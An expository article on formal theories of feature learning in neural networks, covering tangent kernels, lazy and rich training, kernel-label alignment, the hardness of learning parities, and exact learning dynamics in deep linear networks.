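# Formal theories of feature learning and representation alignment in neural networks

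## What it means for a network to learn features

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training until the function fits a set of examples. Each layer between the input and the output computes a vector of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the input. A feature is a function of the input computed within the network, such as the activation of a single neuron or the position of a representation along some direction. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the features. Feature learning is the change in these features during training, to the extent that it depends on the data and the task.

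Formal theories of feature learning aim to derive which features appear, and when, from the components of training. A related body of work concerns alignment, the tendency of weights, gradients and representations to line up with one another, with the task's labels, or across separate networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. The derivation is difficult because these components interact through nonlinear, coupled, high-dimensional equations.

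### A two-layer network and its tangent kernel

The simplest network with features to learn has two layers. For an input vector x it computes

f(x; θ) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x).

Each of the n hidden neurons has a vector of input weights wⱼ and a single output weight aⱼ, and θ denotes all these weights. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The hidden layer's representation of x is the vector with entries σ(w₁·x), …, σ(wₙ·x), and each entry is a feature. The weights wⱼ determine which inputs activate neuron j, so these features can change only if the input weights change.

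Given training inputs x₁, …, x_P with labels y₁, …, y_P, a common measure of error is the squared loss

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Training starts from an initialisation θ₀, usually a set of independent Gaussian random numbers. Gradient descent then repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights and the learning rate η controls the step size. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

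This equation rarely has a closed solution, because f depends on its weights nonlinearly. A Taylor expansion around the initial weights gives a tractable substitute:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) + terms of second and higher order in θ − θ₀.

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the linearised network, which is linear in the weights but generally nonlinear in x. In the two-layer case, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) are σ(wⱼ·x) for the output weights and aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x for the input weights, all evaluated at initialisation. The linearised network is therefore a weighted sum of functions fixed at initialisation, and training only chooses the coefficients.

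The same gradients define a measure of similarity between two inputs, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced under the name in their title:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

Its role becomes clear on applying the chain rule to gradient flow. The prediction at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

An error on training example i moves the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ), so the kernel governs how a correction at one input spreads to others. The formula is exact for any differentiable network under gradient flow, but K ordinarily drifts as the weights do. In the linearised network the gradient stays frozen at θ₀, and K with it. The equation is then linear and has a known solution. If the network's output starts at zero and the matrix **K** of kernel values between training inputs is invertible, training ends at

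f(x) = k(x)ᵀ**K**⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is kernel regression, a classical method. The labels enter only through y. Which inputs count as alike was settled by the architecture and the random initialisation before any label had an effect, and that is the sense in which a fixed kernel means fixed features.

For the two-layer network the kernel splits into two sums,

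K(x, x′) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′) + (x·x′) Σⱼ aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′),

of which the first is the inner product of the two hidden representations. A substantial change in the representation will normally show up in K. The rule has exceptions. Take σ to be the identity, so that f(x) = a·Wx with the input weights as the rows of W, and train only W. The kernel is then |a|²(x·x′), which never changes, yet the hidden activations Wx do.

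### Lazy and rich training

How well the linearised network approximates the real one depends on how far the weights move. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used "lazy training" for the case where the two follow nearly the same path throughout training, and attributed it to the scale of the model's output. Suppose the model outputs zero at initialisation, and multiply its output by a constant α. If α is large, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit labels of fixed size. The second-order term in the Taylor expansion is then of order α × (1/α)² = 1/α, which vanishes as α grows. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for smooth models over any fixed training time, the weights move by O(1/α) and the outputs of the full and linearised models differ by O(1/α). The argument is not specific to neural networks. In the rich regime,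 by contrast, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Chizat and colleagues devised a small experiment that shows the contrast, and Simon and colleagues reproduced it in a larger version. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons labels two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" network with n = 200 neurons learns to match those labels. The student's output is (α/n) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x). Because the inputs are two-dimensional, each wⱼ is a vector in the plane, and one can plot its path during training next to the teacher's three weight vectors.

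With α = 0.1, the student's arrows grow much longer and rotate until they cluster around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, they barely move, but the loss still falls because the lazy student fits the labels by making many tiny adjustments to neurons that still point in their original random directions.

The gradient partly explains the clustering. Under gradient flow, wⱼ moves along aⱼ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))xᵢ, where the sum runs over the training inputs that activate neuron j. Two neurons that respond to the same inputs and have output weights of the same sign therefore move in the same direction. When α is small, the weights have to grow a lot before the output reaches the size of the labels, so this movement can outweigh the random starting direction.

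The original experiment used 20 student neurons and 15 training points, and varied the size of the initial weights instead of an output multiplier. For a two-layer ReLU network these are equivalent, because multiplying all the initial weights by λ has the same effect as multiplying α by λ². Both runs reached nearly zero training loss, so it took test data to distinguish them. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training points and 50 student neurons, the test loss rose with the size of the initialisation and levelled off exactly at that of the linearised model.

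A task with a three-neuron teacher favours a network that can find three directions, so the gap might be smaller on other tasks. Chizat and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network scored 89.7% on test images with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearised; a widened ResNet scored 91.0% and 56.7%. Frozen features explain only part of that gap. The linearised networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned optimisation problem, and another method with unlearned, random features scored 84.2%. The comparison is good evidence that successful networks of this kind do not train lazily, but weaker evidence of how much feature learning improves accuracy.

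In the same period, Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a particular scaling of the weights, the tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found excellent agreement between real networks of practical size and their linearised versions. These findings are compatible with those on CIFAR-10 because the regime depends on how the output scales with width, not on width alone. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that behaviour at finite width varies smoothly between the lazy and rich regimes, and that only an infinite network jumps from one to the other.

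### Three senses of alignment

In the rich regime, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the kernel evolves toward the target function, and this helps most when the initial kernel suits the task badly. To make "toward" precise one needs a score for the match between a kernel and a set of labels, and this is the first thing that "alignment" can mean. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, use

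A = yᵀ**K**y / (‖**K**‖ |y|²),

where ‖**K**‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose four data points have labels y = (1, 1, −1, −1), so that |y|² = 4. If **K** is the identity matrix, each point is similar only to itself. Then yᵀ**K**y = 4 and ‖**K**‖ = 2, so the score is 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5. If **K** = yyᵀ, points with equal labels have similarity 1 and points with opposite labels have similarity −1. Then yᵀ**K**y = 16 and ‖**K**‖ = 4, so the score is 16/(4 × 4) = 1, the maximum. A kernel halfway through learning might look like the sum of these two matrices, which scores 0.94. However, the identity's baseline score is 1/√P for P points, or 0.1 for a hundred points, so raw scores from data sets of different sizes are not comparable.

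A constant offset can also distort the score. Adding 1 to every entry of yyᵀ lowers the score from 1 to 0.71, even though the resulting kernel separates the points just as well. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, remove the problem by subtracting the mean from the features before computing the score. On one of their five data sets, the correlation between a kernel's alignment and its accuracy was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without.

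*Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this kind of alignment is poor in random networks, emerges during training, and is higher in later layers. Alignment can also appear before any visible progress on the task. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones, preprocessed so that they varied equally in all directions. The tangent kernel aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss did not begin to change until about time 300. The effect was weaker on data without that preprocessing.

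"Alignment" can also refer to a relation between quantities inside a single layer, without involving labels. A layer with weight matrix W maps incoming activations h to h′ = Wh. Let g and g′ be the negative gradients of the loss with respect to h and h′. The input side has three matrices of the same size: the average of hhᵀ over the data, the average of ggᵀ, and WᵀW. The output side has the averages of h′h′ᵀ and g′g′ᵀ, and WWᵀ. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as proportionality between any two matrices on the same side, which gives six possible relations. Proportional matrices share their eigenvectors, so if all six relations held, the directions in which activations are largest would also be those that the weights amplify most and to which the loss is most sensitive.

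A single step of gradient descent should produce some tendency of this sort. Karkada derives that the update to W on one example is proportional to g′hᵀ, so every row of the change is a multiple of the incoming activation vector h. Exact proportionality is a much stronger condition, and Ziyin and colleagues themselves think it is very unlikely to hold perfectly in every layer.

Finally, the word is used to compare different networks. The label score above is the normalised inner product of **K** and yyᵀ. Replacing yyᵀ with a second network's kernel matrix, computed on the same inputs, gives one of several measures used to compare the two networks' representations. High similarity between networks does not imply alignment with any task. For example, two very wide networks with random features of the same kind have nearly equal kernels before training, by the law of large numbers.

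### The dispute over defining a feature

Researchers disagree about what a feature is, though they can compute all of these scores without settling the question. Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated" but say everyone accepts one minimal requirement, that the hidden activations on a given input must change from their values at initialisation. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, formalise this by requiring that the last hidden layer's representation change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. Others require a change in the tangent kernel.

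Such definitions are easy to apply to any network, but they count every change, useful or not. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which offer nothing to generalise from. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the amount of change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish the two cases. For a fully connected network on "staircase" functions, whose terms build on one another by adding input variables, it did until they multiplied the network's output by 100, which had little effect on the test error. The amount of change is therefore not a safe proxy for usefulness, though it may still be informative for other architectures and tasks. They propose measuring the quality of features separately, as the test error of kernel regression with the network's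 tangent kernel minus the test error of the network. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) also takes usefulness into account, by including the reduction of estimation error in its definition of feature learning, which it presents as a first attempt.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, use the word "feature" differently, typically to mean a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it, without specifying the structure's mathematical form. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits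 among the things researchers call features, and treats this variety as a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Single neurons have become less popular candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

Part of the confusion arises because "feature" can refer to either of two things that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates: the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal component that carries information, and its content, which is the thing in the world that the information is about. For example, a direction in a layer is a vehicle, and its content might be the presence of a dog in a photograph. A theorem can explain how the direction forms without establishing what it represents. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off between the kernel-based definition, which is mathematically precise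 but hard to interpret, and the interpretability researcher's definition, which is easier to interpret but less precise.

In the student–teacher experiment, the two meanings coincide. The rich student's activations change and settle on the teacher's directions, so a theorist and an interpretability researcher would both say that it had learned the right features. They can check this because the teacher was built with three known directions. Photographs and sentences don't come with a list of the right directions, and Simon and colleagues consider connecting the two meanings for such data an open problem.

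## What a rigorous explanation has to specify

A theory that goes beyond the student–teacher experiment has to state everything that the experimenter fixed there. The claim that a given training procedure produces given features can be proved or refuted only if it specifies the architecture, the input distribution, the target that assigns the labels, the loss, the learning rule and the initialisation. It must also state any limit it relies on, such as infinite width, and define mathematically what counts as a feature. Because the initial weights and the examples are random, the conclusion must include the probability that it holds, along with a training time and a number of examples.

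### The parts of a complete claim

In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) proved a theorem that supplies nearly all of these parts. Their inputs are simplified images, each a sum of patterns, only some of which matter for the label.

| Part of the claim | What the theorem assumes or concludes |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Two layers with 2m hidden neurons; the activation is a ReLU capped at 1 |
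| Input distribution | Each input is the sum of a random subset of D perpendicular patterns. The k relevant patterns have equal, positive correlation with the label; the others are independent of it and of one another |
| Target | The label, +1 or −1, depends only on how many relevant patterns are present |
| Loss | Hinge loss, max(1 − yf(x), 0), plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights |
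| Learning rule | Gradient descent on the average loss over the whole distribution, with artificial noise that smooths the activation |
| Initialisation | Small Gaussian weights, with neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel |
| Limit | None, but k and m must be large enough |
| Feature | The activation of a hidden neuron |
| Conclusion | With probability at least 1 − δ, the classification error is at most ε at some step |

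In the proof, the first gradient step gives a rough version of the useful features, the next improves them, and later steps fit a classifier on top. The proof doesn't give a sample size because it uses the exact average gradient over the distribution, which amounts to unlimited data. The required width grows at least as fast as k¹²/ε^(3/2), so even k = 10 requires about a trillion neurons, up to an unstated constant. The theorem shows that this mechanism can work, but not how large a network a task needs.

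Shi, Wei and Liang's *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* adds a sample size and a more precise definition of a feature. For a neuron with input weights w and threshold b, let G(w, b) be the expected value of yx, with yx set to zero for inputs where w·x ≤ b. At the start of training, the neuron's gradient is roughly a multiple of this vector. A unit vector v is a "gradient feature" if, with probability at least p, a randomly initialised neuron has a G that is nearly parallel to v and not too short.

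Their theorem gives explicit sufficient values for the width, the number of steps and the number of fresh examples per step. It bounds the error by the lowest loss that a small network could reach using only gradient features, plus correction terms. The theorem assumes little about the data beyond bounded inputs and labels. Showing that the bound is small for a particular distribution still requires assumptions about that distribution, to determine which gradient features it produces and how well those features fit its labels.

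### Parity on random bits

Parity functions show why some such assumption is unavoidable. Each input x has d bits, each +1 or −1. For a set S of positions, the parity p_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, so it equals −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1.

Suppose S contains three positions and each bit independently equals +1 with probability 3/4. The label then has a covariance of about 0.19 with each bit in S and zero with every other bit, so a learner can find S by checking one bit at a time. If each bit instead equals +1 with probability 1/2, all of these covariances are zero, although the labelling rule is the same.

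On uniform bits the difficulty extends to every function that a learner might fix in advance. Write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)h(x) over the inputs. Since every bit squares to 1, the product of p_S and p_T is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of S and T. Its average is zero unless S = T, in which case it is 1. The 2^d parities are therefore orthonormal. The functions on 2^d inputs form a space of dimension 2^d, so the parities are a basis of it, and Parseval's identity gives

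Σ_S ⟨g, p_S⟩² = ⟨g, g⟩ = 1

for any function g of unit norm. Dividing by 2^d shows that the average squared correlation of g with a random parity is 2^−d. If S is a random set of exactly k positions, the sum runs over only C(d, k) of the parities, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from d. The sum is then at most 1, and the average at most 1/C(d, k).

For d = 50 and k = 4 there are 230,300 candidate sets, so the bound is about 4.3 in a million, which means a typical correlation of 0.002. The random error in an average over N examples shrinks like 1/√N, so a correlation of that size begins to be distinguishable from the error only after about 230,000 examples.

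A lazy network is in this position because its features are fixed before training. Shi and colleagues used parities to prove that a linear model on data-independent features needs either a number of features or coefficients whose size is exponential in k to bring its loss close to zero on all the image distributions they consider.

### From small correlations to uninformative gradients

In the rich regime the features can move, but gradients drive the movement, and the same bound limits them. With the squared loss, the derivative of the average loss with respect to a weight θⱼ is

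⟨f, ∂f/∂θⱼ⟩ − ⟨p_S, ∂f/∂θⱼ⟩.

Only the second term depends on the target, and it is the correlation of the parity with a function determined by the current weights. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) sums this over all the weights. Let G² be the average squared length of the gradient of f with respect to its weights. For a target drawn at random from a family of M uncorrelated functions, the variance of the loss gradient across targets is at most G²/M. With d = 50 and k = 4, the part of the gradient that carries information about S therefore has a typical length of at most G/480. For a random parity on all subsets of 50 bits, it is at most G divided by about 34 million. The bound holds for every differentiable architecture, so making the network deeper or wider loosens it only if G increases.

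The bound applies at weights chosen without knowledge of S. After one step the weights depend slightly on the target, and in exact arithmetic small differences could accumulate. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model prevents this by adding error. An algorithm in this model chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. Instead of individual examples, it receives the average of φ over the distribution, with an error of up to τ that an adversary may choose.

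Since y is either 1 or −1, any φ has the form φ₀(x) + yφ₁(x), and its average depends on S only through the correlation ⟨φ₁, p_S⟩. By the Parseval bound, this correlation exceeds τ in absolute value for at most a fraction 1/(C(d, k)τ²) of the k-bit parities. For the others, the adversary can return the average of φ₀, which does not depend on S. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of C(d, k)τ² queries to identify a typical parity, which is about a million queries when d = 50, k = 10 and τ = 0.01.

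Shi and colleagues applied this kind of argument to their own image model. They kept the labelling rules, which include parity, but made every pattern appear independently with probability 1/2. Then a statistical-query algorithm cannot do noticeably better than guessing unless the number of queries or the precision 1/τ is at least half the cube root of C(D, k). Their positive theorem thus depends on individual patterns being correlated with the label, and the uniform distribution can remove that correlation.

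### Where the hardness argument stops

Random parities are hard for methods that work with noisy averages, even though the examples contain enough information to identify S. When the bits are written as zeros and ones, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which coordinates belong to S. Gaussian elimination can recover S from slightly more than d noiseless examples. Each example rules out half of all parities, unless its rewritten bits are all zero, and averaging over examples loses this information.

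Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that neural networks can get around the obstacle too. They designed networks in which some parts act as logic circuits and some weights as memory, which the gradient updates overwrite in a controlled way. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at each step, can then emulate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time on polynomially many examples. Their construction uses one example per step, and its initialisation does not depend on the target function. But if each step instead uses the exact average gradient plus Gaussian noise of variance at least 2^(−d/10), no polynomial-size network learns random parities in fewer than 2^(d/10) steps, given similar limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradients. Noise this small would not disturb Gaussian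 elimination.

Numerical precision separates these two cases as much as randomness does. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) analysed gradients averaged over b examples and rounded to a precision ρ. If ρ is below 1/(8b), training a suitably built network can emulate any method that learns from examples. For batches of 100 examples, this takes about ten bits of precision. If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², training can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. Shi and colleagues describe the statistical-query model as covering ordinary mini-batch training, but this result shows that the description needs a condition. A claim about gradient descent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the batch size and the precision.

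Practitioners do not initialise their networks as logic circuits, so these constructions leave open what happens in a standard network. The Parseval bound also averages over parities, so it cannot show that any particular parity is hard to learn, since a designer who knew S could build the answer into the weights. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses both points. It studies two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights and Gaussian noise at every step, where the loss is the negative correlation between output and target. A network with |S| + 1 hidden neurons can represent the parity exactly and reach a loss of −1. Yet for any fixed S that is large enough, training leaves the loss within exp(−|S|/18) of zero with high probability, unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponential in |S|. This happens because the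 gradient is exponentially small at almost all randomly chosen weights, so the weights follow a nearly pure random walk.

The constants in this theorem are loose. With 2,000 input bits, 1,000 hidden neurons, 1,000 steps and noise of unit variance, it applies only to parities of about 1,660 bits or more. The proof also requires the weight distribution to stay nearly symmetric under rotation. Shoshani and Shamir could maintain this symmetry with the squared loss for a single neuron but not for a whole layer, and the case of stochastic gradient descent remains open.

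### Five grades of support

The theorems of Shi and colleagues and of Shoshani and Shamir describe the training path of the weights from initialisation to a stated time. Such theorems give the strongest support that a claim about feature learning can have, because they establish both what the network learns and that training gets there. They leave open whether real data satisfy the hypotheses and whether the result holds at realistic sizes.

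A theorem about end states is weaker than one that follows the weights from the start of training. It describes only the solutions at which training could stop, or the solution that is best by some criterion. That a good solution exists is little evidence that training will find one. Polynomial-size networks can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, but Abbe, Kamath and colleagues point out that no efficient method can learn all of these functions under standard cryptographic assumptions. Minimising the training error is NP-hard in general, even for a network with two hidden neurons.

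The gap can persist when training fits the data perfectly. Consider a ReLU network without biases, trained by gradient flow on a classification task with the logistic loss. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. Lyu and Li showed, in work that Ji and Telgarsky extended, that this direction is a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights for which every example has yf(x) ≥ 1. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the stationary point need not even be a local minimum, so we cannot derive the features by assuming that training finds the smallest such weights.

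Their example has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and two hidden neurons. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron has zero gradient, so it never moves. The first turns towards (0, 1), and the limiting solution has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2. This gives an output of exactly 1 on both inputs, with a total squared weight of 8. Assigning one neuron to each input gives the same outputs with a total of about 3.9, so training reaches a solution with one feature when the optimal solution has two.

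How often this happens depends on the initial weights. If their directions are uniformly random, the probability is about 0.6% for the angles in the example, including the case where the neurons swap roles. A wide layer would almost certainly contain neurons that respond to just one of the inputs, so this failure matters mainly for small networks. Vardi and colleagues found other failures in which every neuron keeps non-zero weights, but they also proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. So whether one can infer the learned features from an optimality principle depends on the architecture.

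Other explanations rest on a calculation with an unproved step. For instance, Abbe and Sandon note that the tiny variance of the gradient does not by itself prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail on random parities, though the inference is natural, and their own construction is a case where it is false. Unproved steps can still lead to correct predictions, and Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. Agreement with experiments is the reason to trust such a calculation, but the calculation does not show where its approximation breaks down.

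An empirical law starts from measurements. Simon and colleagues classify the Neural Feature Ansatz, a proposed relation between a trained layer's weights and the network's average gradients, as an empirical law. Such a law can hold across many networks that no theorem covers, but it does not explain why the relation holds or when it will fail.

Finally, a controlled experiment varies one part of the training set-up and keeps the others fixed, as Chizat and colleagues did with the scale of the initial weights. This can identify a cause, but only in the setting tested. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that a two-layer network stayed at chance on random parities of around 30 bits. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem takes effect only at far larger sizes, so the evidence for failure at 30 bits is experimental and cannot exclude success with longer training or a different initialisation.

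## Exact solutions in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are neural networks without nonlinear activation functions. They are the main example of a system whose weights can be followed throughout training with an explicit formula. A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ maps the input to the hidden layer and W₂ maps the hidden layer to the output. Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, the network can represent only linear maps, however many layers it has.

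Extra layers do change the training, because gradient flow adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately and the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other. The smallest case has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, so f(x) = abx for two weights a and b. If the only example is x = 1 with a positive label σ, the loss is ½(σ − ab)², a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights. Its gradient is zero along the curve ab = σ, where the fit is perfect, and at the origin, a = b = 0. The origin is a saddle because the loss falls if a and b grow from zero with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A network with small initial weights starts near this saddle, where the gradient is tiny, so it takes a long time to leave.

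### One equation for each mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this picture to full matrices. Let C be the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀ over the training examples, which records how the outputs vary with the inputs, and let M be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁M) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁M)W₁ᵀ.

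The data enter only through C and M. To solve the equations, Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are whitened, which means that M is the identity matrix: the inputs vary equally in all directions and have no correlations. They also assumed a special form for the initial weights, based on the singular value decomposition

C = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit directions in the input space, and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular unit directions in the output space. The singular value σₖ measures how strongly the output varies along uₖ when the input varies along vₖ. (In this section σ always means a singular value, since a linear network has no activation function.) Each term of the sum is a mode. The initial weights are aligned if every mode has a hidden direction rₖ to itself:

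W₁ = b₁r₁v₁ᵀ + b₂r₂v₂ᵀ + … and W₂ = a₁u₁r₁ᵀ + a₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …,

where the rₖ are also perpendicular unit vectors. Substituting these into the training equations separates the modes completely. Each one obeys da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab), exactly as in the network with one hidden neuron. The strength of the mode, s = ab, therefore changes at the rate (a² + b²)(σ − s). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2s and

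ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

The learning rate only rescales t. Growth is proportional to s while s is small, and it stops when s reaches σ. Starting from s₀, the solution is

s(t) = σe^(2σt) / (e^(2σt) − 1 + σ/s₀),

an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ).

### Strong modes first

Suppose a network learns the attributes of four items: a large animal, a small animal, a large plant and a small plant. Each item has its own input unit, so M is the identity. Four output attributes equal +1 for animals and −1 for plants. A fifth equals +½ for the large item of each kind and −½ for the small one. Then C has two modes, one with σ = 4 that separates animals from plants and one with σ = 1 that separates large items from small ones.

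Starting from s = 0.001, the animal–plant mode reaches half strength at t ≈ 1.04 and the size mode at t ≈ 3.45. The animal–plant mode climbs from 10% to 90% of its final strength between t = 0.76 and t = 1.31, when the size mode is still at about 1%. The loss therefore falls from 8.5 to just under 0.5, stays near that level for a while, and then falls towards zero.

The hidden representation changes in the same order. It equals the sum of bₖ(vₖ·x)rₖ over the modes, so its features are the projections of the input onto each vₖ. Each feature becomes large when the network learns its mode. At t = 2 the two animals still have nearly identical hidden representations, which separate later. Saxe and colleagues connect this with child development, in which children distinguish broad categories before fine ones.

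A single-layer network shows no such order. With whitened inputs its modes obey ds/dt = σ − s, so all of them approach their final values at the same rate. For L layers that start with equal strength, the equation is ds/dt = L s^(2 − 2/L)(σ − s). Solving it for the example gives these times to half strength:

| Layers | Initial strength s₀ | Mode with σ = 4 | Mode with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
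| 2 | 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.37 | 9.14 |

If every layer starts at scale ε, the initial plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε) with two layers and to 1/ε^(L−2) with three or more. Two-layer networks therefore need extremely small initial weights to separate their modes cleanly. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) credits Gissin and colleagues with showing that greater depth substantially relaxes this requirement.

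The delay comes more from the small product of the weights than from depth itself. Saxe and colleagues calculated that the number of training steps levels off as depth increases if s₀ stays fixed and each depth uses its best learning rate. They confirmed this by training networks of up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits.

An aligned start is impractical because it requires knowing the singular vectors of C in advance, but small random weights come close enough to one for the formula to be useful. Saxe and colleagues generated a task with 32 items and 1,000 attributes from a five-level tree, and found that the predicted curves approximated those of randomly initialised linear networks reasonably well. The main discrepancy was a delay, which occurred because modes that share hidden directions compete until they become perpendicular.

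### A conserved difference between layers

In the equations for a and b, the squares a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(σ − ab), so a² − b² never changes. The full matrices obey the same law. Write E for C − W₂W₁M, so that dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀE and dW₂/dt = EW₁ᵀ. By the product rule,

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂ = d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt.

The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. The derivation does not depend on the form of E, so the law also holds for unwhitened inputs and other differentiable losses. It also applies to every pair of adjacent layers in a deeper linear network. The law requires gradient flow, and Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) point out in *Get rich quick* that finite steps and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent break it.

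If the initial weights are small, the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ starts near zero and stays there, even after the weights have grown large. The hidden directions in which W₁ produces the largest activations are therefore the ones that W₂ amplifies most. This alignment between neighbouring layers follows from the symmetry of the training equations, whatever the task. In a linear network, it also fixes the exponent of the Neural Feature Ansatz at 1/L.

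The number of outputs limits how many features such a network can learn. With one output, W₂ is a single row and W₂ᵀW₂ has rank one. W₁ must then be close to rank one, so every hidden neuron responds to the same input direction. With ten outputs, there can be at most ten such directions.

### Silent alignment

The conservation law relates the layers to each other, but the timing of their alignment with the task requires a separate calculation. Atanasov and colleagues carried it out for a network a·Wx with small random weights, whitened inputs and the target σβ·x, where β is a unit vector. While the output is close to zero, the error is nearly the whole target, and the equations reduce to

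da/dt ≈ σWβ and dW/dt ≈ σaβᵀ.

Every change to W is a multiple of βᵀ, so training changes the first layer's response only along β. The sum a + Wβ grows like e^(σt), while the difference a − Wβ shrinks like e^(−σt). After a time of order 1/σ, the growing part outweighs the random initialization. The tangent kernel is then proportional to x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′), which gives extra weight to similarity along the task direction.

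The size of the initial weights hardly affects this alignment time, but it does affect when the loss falls, which is at roughly ln(σ/s₀)/(2σ). Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the interval in which the kernel has aligned with the task but the loss has barely fallen. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, and it accounts for the gap they measured on handwritten zeros and ones. After aligning, the kernel only grows in overall size, so the trained network computes almost the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel. This unexpectedly links the two regimes, since rich training ends in a kernel method whose kernel has been shaped by the labels.

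The derivation tracks its errors, but Atanasov and colleagues say they favoured transparency over rigour. With several outputs, the derivation requires the slowest mode to align before the fastest begins to reduce the loss, so 1/σ_min must be much smaller than ln(σ_max/s₀)/σ_max. In the example with four items and s₀ = 0.001, these values are 1 and about 2.1, so the phases would overlap. With three or more layers, shrinking the initial weights delays alignment and the fall in the loss by the same factor, so the theory no longer guarantees a wide gap between them. Alignment still came first in simulations of such networks.

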